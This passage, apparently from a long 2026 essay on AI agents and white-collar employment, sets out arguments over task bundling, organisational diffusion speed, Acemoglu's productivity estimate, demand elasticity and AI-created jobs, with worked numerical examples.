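Chin and colleagues also looked at postings in which clients wanted AI skills or tools, or someone to improve AI output. These postings include slightly more tasks than others and combine tasks that clients seldom ordered together before. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52 per cent higher than for other postings in the same category and month. This suggests that clients who use AI are putting together broader projects instead of buying ever smaller fragments of work. However, these are advertised budgets, and the researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers work well together.

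### Why it matters which tasks go

Two occupations can lose the same share of their tasks with opposite results. David Autor and the economist Neil Thompson attribute the difference to whether automation removes a job's expert tasks or its easier ones. They define expert tasks as solving problems and making decisions that require special knowledge and training.

Gans illustrates the argument with an accounting clerk. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions, problems and conversations with clients. Fewer people can do this more demanding job, so pay may rise while employment falls. In another occupation, technology may remove the hardest diagnostic or administrative task. More people then qualify for the remaining work, so employment may rise and pay may fall.

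An occupation can therefore lose workers while its wages rise, as happened at travel agencies. Existing staff are also at risk in the opposite case, where an occupation gains workers while its wages fall. Someone who spent years learning the difficult task keeps the job but has to compete with people who never needed to learn it.

In his July talk, Garicano distinguished between "AI below", where one expert directs many AI systems, and "AI above", where AI supplies the expertise and a less trained person makes the decisions. The first arrangement needs few people and could pay them very well. The second could create decent jobs for people without specialist training, and Garicano thinks it might help rebuild the middle class. An employer that cares about total wages will compare the two, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will choose the one with more jobs.

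People in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who each have their own mix of skills and choose the occupation that suits it best. Automation changes how much each task counts within an occupation, which changes the value of each worker's mix. They find that this can change earnings greatly and very unevenly, even if nobody is displaced.

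Suppose two consultants earn the same pay. One scores 8 for analysis and 4 for dealing with clients, and the other scores 4 and 8. If each task makes up half the job, both average 6. If AI takes over most of the analysis, and analysis shrinks to a fifth of the job, the analyst's average falls to 4.8 and the other consultant's rises to 7.2. If pay follows these averages, the analyst's pay falls by 20 per cent and the other consultant's rises by 20 per cent, although neither's skills have changed.

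In Freund and Mann's model, workers who lose value in one occupation can look for another that rewards their skills, so employment figures can look healthy while many people's earnings suffer. Finding such an occupation is harder if AI is good at the same skill everywhere, as Amodei expects. Matthias Fahn of the University of Hong Kong and his co-authors give a similar warning. In their model of how firms motivate staff, AI can lower wages, make workers worse off and even reduce profits, and workers resist it most where it threatens the extra pay that makes a job good.

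### Authority and liability

Garicano thinks the case goes beyond separation costs, because companies also need people to make decisions that others will accept. Marketing wants more advertising, engineers want more computing power and lawyers want more checks, so somebody has to decide who loses. No contract settles everything in advance. A building contract may set a deadline without specifying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore call the power to settle such matters residual decision rights.

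Garicano gives three reasons why AI can't hold this authority at present.

- **Private knowledge.** A manager needs to know things that colleagues won't write down, because sharing them would weaken their own position. They tell only people they trust, and trust depends partly on expecting the other person to be around tomorrow and to suffer if they break their word.
- **Liability.** Someone has to pay or take the blame when things go wrong. A company can fire a chief executive after a failed product launch and move on, but nobody can sue an AI agent, and replacing one doesn't reassure anyone in the same way.
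- **Fairness.** People who can't judge whether a decision was right look at how it was made. They may accept an outcome they dislike if an accountable person listened to them first, which Garicano considers a large part of what meetings are for.

He accepts that AI could in principle acquire such standing. Human managers rely on company registers, professional licences and courts that took centuries to develop, and AI has no equivalent. This part of the argument is persuasive because it holds even if a model makes better decisions than the manager, since the model still can't be held accountable for them.

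It protects fewer jobs than it may seem to, however. The company can be liable for what its software does, so the law may require a responsible owner without requiring a large staff. Where a person does have to sign, one person can sign for many agents. If checking a file takes a tenth as long as preparing it, requiring a human to approve every file preserves about a tenth of the work. Junior staff also rarely have authority to lose. A graduate who prepares spreadsheets for a manager doesn't decide who gets the budget, so Garicano's argument is a poor answer to a forecast about entry-level jobs.

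### How a protected senior job can eliminate a junior one

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that bundling can even disadvantage junior staff. In his model, the wage for a job depends on its most expert task. Giving easier tasks to whoever holds the job wastes expensive time, but if somebody else does them, each person who receives the work has to reconstruct what the previous one did. Employers draw the boundaries between jobs where these two costs balance.

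A law firm might have a senior lawyer who costs $200 an hour and a junior who costs $50. If the junior drafts a contract in four hours, and the senior spends half an hour getting familiar with the draft and an hour advising the client, the work costs $500. If the senior did everything without AI, taking three hours to draft and one to advise, it would cost $800, so the firm hires juniors.

If the firm adds an agent that costs next to nothing, the senior can direct it and check its draft in half an hour, then spend an hour advising the client as before, for a total of 300 dollars. A junior with the same agent might finish the draft in an hour, but the senior would still have to get familiar with it, and the total would be 350 dollars, so the firm does better without the junior. The senior still works an hour and a half per contract, but the firm no longer needs the junior's four hours.

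The cost of handing work over protects the senior's job in Garicano's account, but here it makes the junior too expensive. Gans's abstract states the general result that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* article that applies the idea to software, where juniors and contractors mostly write code to somebody else's specification. Their jobs are weak bundles, unlike the jobs of the people who decide what the code should do.

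Garicano agrees that the disruption of junior career ladders is real. His objection that Amodei confuses tasks with jobs is weaker for jobs that consist mainly of one or two separable tasks, and entry-level jobs are the most likely to fit that description. His theory gives good reasons to doubt that half of all accountants or managers will lose their jobs, but much weaker reasons to doubt that firms will need only half as many trainees.

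Gans also finds that automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it and use the results. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, the job of the person who has that knowledge can become broader. A hospital whose AI reads scans could have its radiologists oversee the model too, or hire a specialist to do that and have senior doctors concentrate on consultations. An employer may make only small adjustments for years and then reorganise several jobs at once.

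### When an agent can do the rest of the job

AI can reduce the cost of separation. An agent that keeps a full record of a case and writes a clear summary saves the next person from starting again, as the last of Allianz's seven agents does for the claims handler. In the earlier example, that could cut the cost from 12 dollars to 2, turning a strong bundle into a weak one even if the AI got no better at the task itself. Gans likewise finds that AI can change how work is divided into jobs without automating any of it, because less context gets lost between workers.

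Partial automation can also weaken a firm's reason for combining tasks in one job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a workflow of three tasks that need different levels of skill. If handing work over took no time, the cheapest arrangement would be three specialists. When hand-offs take time, the firm combines the first two tasks, because otherwise an expensive worker would sit idle while the work changed hands. If AI then does the first task and a person only has to check it, the combined job may need less skill and pay a lower wage. Idle time then costs the firm less in wages, so it has less reason to keep the tasks together. But shorter tasks are also cheaper to combine, so the model doesn't imply that jobs will always become narrower.

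Employers may have a reason to automate whole jobs without first using AI to help workers. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that bringing AI into an existing organisation is costly, so a firm is more likely to invest if it can automate a whole job. A firm would not spend 100,000 dollars to automate one task and save 60,000 dollars in wages, but it would spend that much to automate the entire job and save 300,000 dollars. High adoption costs therefore protect workers for a while, but they also make the eventual change more likely to be large.

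An agent that can do every task in the bundle is a more fundamental problem for the theory, because no work is left to hand back to a person. The Hangzhou manager's objection to constant switching between AI and staff would no longer apply if the AI could also recognise what a customer leaves unsaid. In the two-task example, the employer would compare 29 dollars with the few dollars it costs to run the agent instead of with 33. Separation costs can protect a job almost completely, but only until AI can do the last task.

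Serôdio accepts that automation happens once AI can do all the tasks more cheaply, but thinks this point may come slowly or never. Firms hire people partly because no contract can describe in advance everything they will need, and a wage buys someone's willingness to deal with whatever comes up. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for trust between the two sides. This argument explains why firms employ people instead of buying each task from a contractor, but it is a less convincing reason to employ a person when an agent will also follow instructions nobody could have written in advance. Serôdio also argues that computing power may be scarce enough for firms to reserve it for what AI does best, which would leave work for people even if AI were cheaper at every task.

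Authority and liability would still keep some people in work, because neither depends on what agents can't do. That group would be much smaller than the "messy middle" in which Garicano places most careers. Everyone else is protected only as long as their job includes a task that agents can't do well enough and that is costly to separate from the rest. Under those conditions, Garicano's argument that exposure scores exaggerate job losses holds, and it is compatible with steep cuts in junior hiring. The argument can't show how long the conditions will last, because that depends on how quickly agents learn the tasks that now keep jobs from being split up.

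## The case that organisations, not AI's abilities, will set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil counts among the "patient", think offices would change slowly even if agents learned those tasks soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "normal", a word they also apply to electricity and the internet, because they think it has to go through the same stages as earlier technologies before it transforms the economy. They expected this to take decades.

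### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the development of products that use it. Then comes adoption, when people and companies decide to use a product, and finally diffusion, when they change their organisations, rules and habits to suit it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists what slows each stage. For an insurer, the stages might look like this:

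| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model that can read an insurance policy | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Product development | A set of agents that processes a whole claim | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | Claims handlers start using the agents | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | The insurer redraws jobs and changes who approves payments | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

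A breakthrough in the first stage may do little to speed up the last. AI can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

An AI company can now give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but its use can spread much more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason step by step before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day. The figure shows how far use can lag behind access, but it is a poor measure of how quickly people take up AI now because it predates most of the growth in agents.

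The most important claim for jobs is that better models won't remove the obstacles to diffusion. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competition to use up some of the gains, for example in law. If AI lets one side in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, the other side has to answer them, and both still need their lawyers.

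Some people could still lose their jobs, even if most do not. Narayanan compares AI to the internet, which most office workers now use all day. Over a few decades, the internet decimated some professions, such as travel agents, and helped people do their work in most others, with only a small effect on productivity. He expects AI to take a similar course, with people spending more of their time specifying what it should do and supervising it.

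### What changed in the 2026 version

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They sort views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles outside the technology. Many AI executives take only the first seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions often take only the second. Kapoor and his co-authors want more research from people who take both seriously.

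Their central claim is still that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They now expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but this is a small concession because the 2025 guide already argued that the effects would be gradual even if AI advanced rapidly.

They have changed their minds more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 they barely discussed it and thought the field was nowhere close to it, though they admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. They now put measuring it first on their research agenda. In their first tests, agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily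 checked results, where it has improved rapidly.

The two essays also treat the obstacles differently. The original used them to predict a slow transition, whereas the four theses at the start of the new one give no timescale. The new essay criticises people who identify an obstacle and stop there. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, it argues for working out how to make the trials faster. This is a sensible research programme, but it makes the position less reassuring for office workers. If a claims handler's job is protected by a slow organisation, anyone who speeds up the organisation also shortens that protection.

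### Why electric factories and office computers took so long

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. Early buyers of electric motors often kept most of this equipment. In the "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shafting that drove several machines, so the factory's layout stayed much the same.

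The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support heavy shafts. Owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials then moved through the factory faster, and workers spent less time carrying them.

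All this took about forty years from the first power stations of the early 1880s. Electricity supplied roughly 10 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1900, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Electricity explains only part of this growth, because employers had another reason to reorganise. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier.

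Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about forty years after companies bought their first computers. David and Wright attribute part of the delay to how offices used personal computers, which companies often added to existing mainframes and used as little more than terminals. Staff produced better-looking documents and more reports, but the organisation of work hardly changed. The output figures also left out some benefits, such as airline reservation desks that answered the phone around the clock.

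### How much of this applies to software

Many causes of the delay in electrification don't apply to agents. An insurer doesn't have to wait for a power line before it can use them, for example. Factory owners were reluctant to scrap buildings and steam engines that still worked, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only from about 1914 to 1917. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records from North Carolina, where the share of textile producers using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, or if they belonged to a corporation, which could probably raise money more easily than a partnership or a single owner.

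Countries that electrified later also did it faster. By 1930 Japan was further through the transition than the United States, although it depended entirely on borrowed technology. Many of its small workshops had never mechanised, so they could go straight to electric motors. More recently, computing raised productivity faster and by more than steam did in its early years, according to an IMF article (2025), which concludes that society has become better at using new technology. Forty years is therefore probably much too long an estimate for agents.

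The computer is harder to dismiss as a precedent because, like an AI agent, it didn't need a new building, yet companies still took years to change how people worked around it. In 2003 David and Wright hoped that networked computers would soon take over purchase orders, invoices and shipment tracking, tasks they compared to carrying materials in old factories. More than two decades later, companies are still automating this kind of work, now with agents. Unlike a personal computer, though, an agent might help a company work out how to reorganise.

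David and Wright warn against using the history of electricity to predict how quickly a later technology will spread. That history is a good reason to expect a delay, but not one of any particular length. It also offers only limited reassurance about what happens to workers afterwards. Damron found that factories that electrified paid higher average wages, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell, which is consistent with machines and energy replacing unskilled workers.

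### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States over ten years.

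1. AI could help with 19.9 per cent of tasks, weighted by pay.
2. It would be profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. That makes 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. On these tasks, AI would save 27 per cent of labour costs.
4. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 per cent.
5. Productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

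On the same figures, AI saves 27 per cent of the labour in 4.6 per cent of tasks, so the economy needs only about 1.2 per cent less labour for the same output.

Later evidence suggests that three of the inputs are too low or out of date. Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent is based on the 2023 exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and is much closer to their estimate for a model alone than to their estimate for a model with additional software, which is largely what agents add. Mouchel and colleagues' new ratings for 2026 raised some occupations and lowered others, so they can't simply replace his figure.

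The 23 per cent came from research on computer vision, which often needs cameras and a model trained for one purpose. A general language model can do many office tasks without either. In computing jobs, Anthropic's observed exposure for 2025 was already more than a third of the theoretical figure. But computing is ahead of most other fields, and people may use AI for a task without saving their employer any money.

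The 27 per cent is the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, in which people still did the task with an AI assistant's help. If an agent does the task and a person only reviews it, the saving can be much larger. Furman's guess that 10 people could now do much of the work of 35 implies a saving of about 70 per cent, although that is one economist's judgement about an unusual office.

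If all three inputs should be twice as high, the productivity gain is eight times as large, about 5.3 per cent over ten years, and the labour saving rises from 1.2 per cent to about 10 per cent. Saving a tenth of all paid work would be a large change, especially if most of it were in offices, but it would be far from ending white-collar employment. Acemoglu's method also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the speed of research, so it can't rule out the scenarios that worry Amodei most.

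### What economists expected in 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026), the survey that gave rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance, also asked how such progress would affect the economy. The respondents were academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

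The typical respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to change only a little. The median growth forecast was 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the usual medium-term forecasts. The groups expected labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) to fall slightly, by about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the figure for moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61 per cent, so the economists weren't simply dismissing the technology.

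Their forecasts changed considerably when the researchers told them to assume rapid progress. Annual growth rose to around 4 per cent. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the economists' forecasts of participation, which was 62.6 per cent in 2025:

| Assumed AI progress | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2 per cent |
| Moderate | 57.0 per cent |
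| Rapid | 55.0 per cent |

In the rapid scenario, AI accounts for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The forecast fall doesn't include people who are made redundant but keep looking for work, because they still count as participating in the labour force.

The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their range for participation was 54.7 to 62.3 per cent in 2030 and 45.5 to 61 per cent in 2050, leaving out the most extreme tenth at each end. The low end for 2030 is below the median forecast for 2050. The median economist seems to share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that even very capable AI would take decades to have its full effect.

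These answers will probably go out of date more slowly than the 14 per cent figure, because they assume that AI succeeds. The experts disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about AI's economic effects, so they could agree on how good the next models will be and still disagree about jobs.

### Agents that do the integration, and firms with nothing to reorganise

Someone who expects faster change can reply that agents will do much of the work of adopting agents. Connecting an agent to an old claims system mostly means reading documentation, writing code and testing it, and agents are getting better at all three. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, but customers may not need that help for long.

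Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving itself. An agent may be able to link an insurer's claims records to weather data in an afternoon, but it can't give itself permission to pay claims without human review or make a department head agree to a smaller staff.

How much this matters depends on how much of the delay is technical. Suppose a company needs two years for the technical work and then one year to reorganise. If agents cut the technical work by 90 per cent, the total falls from 36 months to about 14. If the technical work takes one year and the reorganisation two, the same cut reduces the total only to about 25 months. Agents might shorten the reorganisation too, by helping managers plan it, but people would still have to agree to the plan.

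Amodei's point about start-ups is harder to answer, because a new firm can design its jobs around agents from the first day. The history of electricity partly supports him, since Japan's small workshops gained from having little old equipment to replace. Many American manufacturers that adopted AI did worse at first and grew faster later, with young firms generally faring better than old ones.

But established firms can buy the new technology too. In the 1920s two large companies set out to dominate Japan's match industry, and many small factories survived by installing machines with electric motors. New firms are also likely to speed up change mainly in fields that are easy to enter, such as software and marketing. Banks and hospitals, and their office workers, have more time to adapt.

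## The case that demand and new work will absorb displaced workers

Even if companies need fewer people for the same work, those they let go may find other jobs. The group that Tawil calls the "excited" expects this, though some members are much surer than others. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan think markets will create enough work without any change in policy. Andreessen has written that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". The economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think displaced workers could find new work if companies have good reasons to build AI that helps workers, and if workers get help to learn new skills. Autor calls his account of how AI could restore middle-class jobs "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

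Both groups rely on the same three mechanisms. Cheaper services may attract more customers, people may spend what they save on something else, and new kinds of work may appear.

### How much more a firm has to sell

Suppose a law firm charges 100 dollars for a standard contract, and 70 of that pays for staff. If a free AI tool saves 30 per cent of the staff's time, labour costs fall by 21 dollars. If the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients, the price falls by 21 per cent, to 79 dollars.

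What happens to jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Each contract now takes 0.7 times as much labour as before, so:

employment relative to before = 0.7 × 0.79^(−elasticity)

| Elasticity | Contracts sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +13 per cent | −21 per cent |
| 1 | +27 per cent | −11 per cent |
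| 1.5 | +42 per cent | about the same |
| 2 | +60 per cent | +12 per cent |

The break-even elasticity is about 1.5. It is higher than 1 because rent and other costs don't change, so a 30 per cent fall in labour per contract lowers the price by only 21 per cent.

If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price stays at 100 dollars, clients buy no more and employment falls by 30 per cent, however elastic demand is. If the firm passes on half of it, employment still falls by about 13 per cent at an elasticity of 2. Amodei expects competition to force older firms to cut staff, but competition also forces firms to lower their prices, which saves jobs in this example.

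Tan expects cheaper legal drafting, scan analysis and coding to increase demand for lawyers, radiologists and engineers. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless. Tawil is less sure about law, because companies may not sue each other twice as often if lawsuits cost half as much.

The argument is weaker for back-office staff, whose work is usually a small part of the cost of what their employer sells. If payroll and accounts make up 2 per cent of a carmaker's costs, making them 21 per cent cheaper reduces the price of a car by about 0.4 per cent. A price cut that small won't raise car sales enough to give the payroll clerks as much work as before.

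### Bank tellers and hand-weavers

Bank tellers are the usual example of demand saving jobs from automation. In a 2015 history of workplace automation that Gans cites, Autor reports that the number of tellers per American branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, as cash machines took over routine work. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40 per cent more of them in cities. The total number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010.

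Deregulation also allowed banks to open more branches, so cash machines were only part of the reason teller jobs survived. The number of tellers later fell, once customers could bank on their phones and had less reason to visit a branch.

Strong demand didn't help the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century. Cloth became much cheaper and people bought far more of it, but power looms did the weaving, so the extra sales created factory jobs but hardly any work for hand-weavers.

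Employment in an office could rise at first and then fall as AI improves. If the elasticity is 2 and AI saves half of the law firm's labour instead of 30 per cent, employment ends up 18 per cent higher than before AI. Once AI saves more than about 82 per cent, employment is lower than before AI. At 90 per cent, the firm sells more than seven times as many contracts with 27 per cent fewer people. Employment growth in the early years of automation is therefore weak evidence about employment in later years.

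### Spending the savings on other people's time

Customers who pay less for contracts can spend the difference elsewhere. Farming, the largest precedent, employed about 41 per cent of American workers in 1900, 16 per cent by 1945, 4 per cent by 1970 and 2 per cent by 2000, according to QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Food became cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they bought more manufactured goods and later more services, and workers moved into those industries.

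This is more encouraging about where an economy ends up than about the transition. Farming's share of the workforce fell by only about half a percentage point a year between 1900 and 1970, so many families could adjust by the children choosing different occupations from their parents. Office workers would have far less time if Amodei's forecast were right.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects AI to cause a similar shift towards what he calls the relational sector: goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance. As AI makes standardised products cheaper, he thinks people will spend much of the money this frees up on human attention and on things few others can have.

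His main evidence is about what people buy as they get richer. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that found rising incomes explain over three-quarters of past shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

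Imas also reports experiments on exclusivity. In one, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, couldn't have it. In another, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person but only 21 per cent if AI had helped to make it. These results support the idea that human involvement can be part of a product's value, but they are less informative about how many people could earn a living from it.

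The economist Philip Trammell raised a good objection in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers and artisans since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept creating other things to buy, and he expects AI to speed up such invention. Comparing rich and poor households today can't rule out this effect, because both choose from the same products. But performers are a small part of the relational sector, which is already large. Imas puts employment in its main categories, which include education, care and hospitality, at nearly 50 million Americans.

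Imas claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that workers will keep their current share of national income. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that make standardised goods for export may be at greater risk.

Garicano accepts that spending will shift but asks, in Silicon Continent, what office workers, consultants and middle managers would do in such an economy. He answers that many of them will keep their current jobs, because those jobs are hard to split up. If he is wrong, Imas's argument implies that their new work would mostly be in a different profession.

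### Occupations nobody has thought of yet

Tawil notes that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those occupations, so our inability to name the new jobs of 2040 is no reason to think there won't be any. But that change took 78 years. If the share of jobs in new occupations had grown by the same amount every year, it would have reached only about 4 per cent after five years. The 60 per cent figure also doesn't show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones.

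Automation has had opposite effects on employment in different places. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that bought automated industrial equipment between 1994 and 2018. Employment at these firms rose by 23 per cent, apparently because they used the machines to make new products. In the United States, industrial robots reduced local employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. The American finding is more relevant to whether an economy absorbs displaced workers, because a growing firm may be taking business and jobs from its competitors.

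AI is already creating new office jobs. Companies need people to decide what to use agents for, test them, check their output and connect them to old software. According to Noahpinion, the new tasks so far probably match or slightly exceed those AI has replaced, although the measure behind this estimate counts companies instead of jobs.

Many of these jobs exist because of something agents still do badly. A person who corrects an agent's mistakes has less to do when the next model makes fewer of them. Amodei's warning that AI will be good at the new jobs too is most convincing here, and even Imas regards monitoring and prompting AI as transitional work. Jobs that customers want a human to do are safer, but most of them are not office jobs.

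### A million new jobs, by one count

AI has created about one million jobs in the United States, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026. The estimate rests largely on comparisons with wider trends:

- Five industries at the centre of the data-centre boom, including electrical contracting, have added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest.
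- Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists have gained about 730,000 more jobs since 2022 than they would have if they had grown in line with other professional occupations.

Growth above the trend can have other causes, such as power companies upgrading the grid, and The Economist acknowledges that AI didn't create all of these jobs. Others have tried to count AI jobs directly. LinkedIn counts about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025, and Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, estimates that around a million jobs wouldn't exist without AI. So AI has plausibly created several hundred thousand jobs, but some of these may be old jobs with new names. If a company renames a software developer's job "AI engineer", total employment stays the same.

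The Economist compares its figure of a million with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI. This makes the balance look better than it is, because the layoffs don't include vacancies that companies never advertised. The Economist also suggests that cheaper legal work may have increased demand for paralegals, whose numbers rose by about 11 per cent between 2023 and 2025. That suggestion deserves some caution, because *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist* compared an earlier claim, of a 21 per cent rise over three years, with official data and found significant problems.

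Goldman Sachs economists made a similar estimate for construction in December 2026. They estimated that employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The figure is not a count of people, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. World Economic Forum economists also expect data centres to create few jobs, according to *WEF Economists Reveal AI Boom's Catch* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

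Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that AI reduced American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year, after counting gains in occupations where it helps workers. By June 2026 the bank put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. Over the following six months its estimate of construction jobs rose from 212,000 to 319,000, a gain of about 18,000 a month. If both estimates are right and the loss stayed the same, AI's overall effect on employment was slightly positive in that period, but only because of temporary construction work.

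### Who could take these jobs

Many of the new jobs are for electricians, cooling specialists and technicians, whom employers are struggling to find. The Economist reports that when a visiting economist from an industry association asked the chief executive of a transformer factory what she needed most, she asked whether he could run one of the production lines. Data centres advertise wages about 40 per cent higher than those for comparable installation and maintenance work elsewhere.

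These shortages leave room for more workers, but a claims handler can't simply move into one of these jobs. An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, and the building sites may be far from the office that closed. The new professional jobs are no easier to enter, because they mostly require engineering or mathematics. Meanwhile, the number of secretaries and administrative assistants has fallen by roughly 15 per cent since January 2023, and the number of customer service workers has fallen by about 10 per cent.

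Some growing jobs require little training. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* forecasts more demand for fast-food workers, cleaners and home carers, and about 500,000 net new jobs by 2030 to meet demand for power. A displaced office worker could start work as a cleaner next week, but probably for much less money.

*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a study by Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei of Americans who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. These workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger ones. AI may not have caused all of these job losses, since people in exposed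 occupations also lose work for other reasons.

The figures resemble what Goldman found for workers displaced by technology over the previous four decades. For years afterwards, their earnings grew more slowly than those of other displaced workers. But ten-year losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, which is moderately good news for many office staff.

Retraining has a poor record. Tawil describes research on a major American programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Courses in technical subjects and health care tend to do better than those in sales or services, but technical occupations are among the most exposed to AI. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when somebody takes a lower-paid job, looks more promising. Research suggests that it raised the long-term earnings of workers displaced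 by foreign trade. This evidence favours Autor's version of the argument over Andreessen's, because displaced workers may not get the jobs that markets create.

### When the people laid off are also the customers

The argument so far depends on someone spending the savings. But workers who lose their salaries buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an industry in which this lost demand leads companies to automate too much, even though they can all see the danger.

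Suppose ten equal firms each consider replacing one worker. Each replacement saves the firm $30,000 a year, but the worker's lost spending costs the ten firms $40,000 in profit, or $4,000 each. A firm therefore gains $26,000 by replacing its worker, whatever the others do. If all ten replace a worker, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000, so each ends up $10,000 worse off. An agreement not to replace workers wouldn't work, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

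The result depends on how much of the lost spending is replaced. The model's basic version makes the extreme assumption that the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. Displaced workers recover some income through new jobs or benefits, and the more they recover, the weaker the trap.

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) extended this idea to the whole economy and alarmed investors when it appeared in February. Written as a memo from June 2028, it describes companies that replace office staff with agents, spend the savings on more AI and then cut more staff. In the memo, unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, share prices fall 38 per cent and formerly well-paid homeowners default on their mortgages. Citrini, which analyses the economy for investors, called it a scenario, not a prediction.

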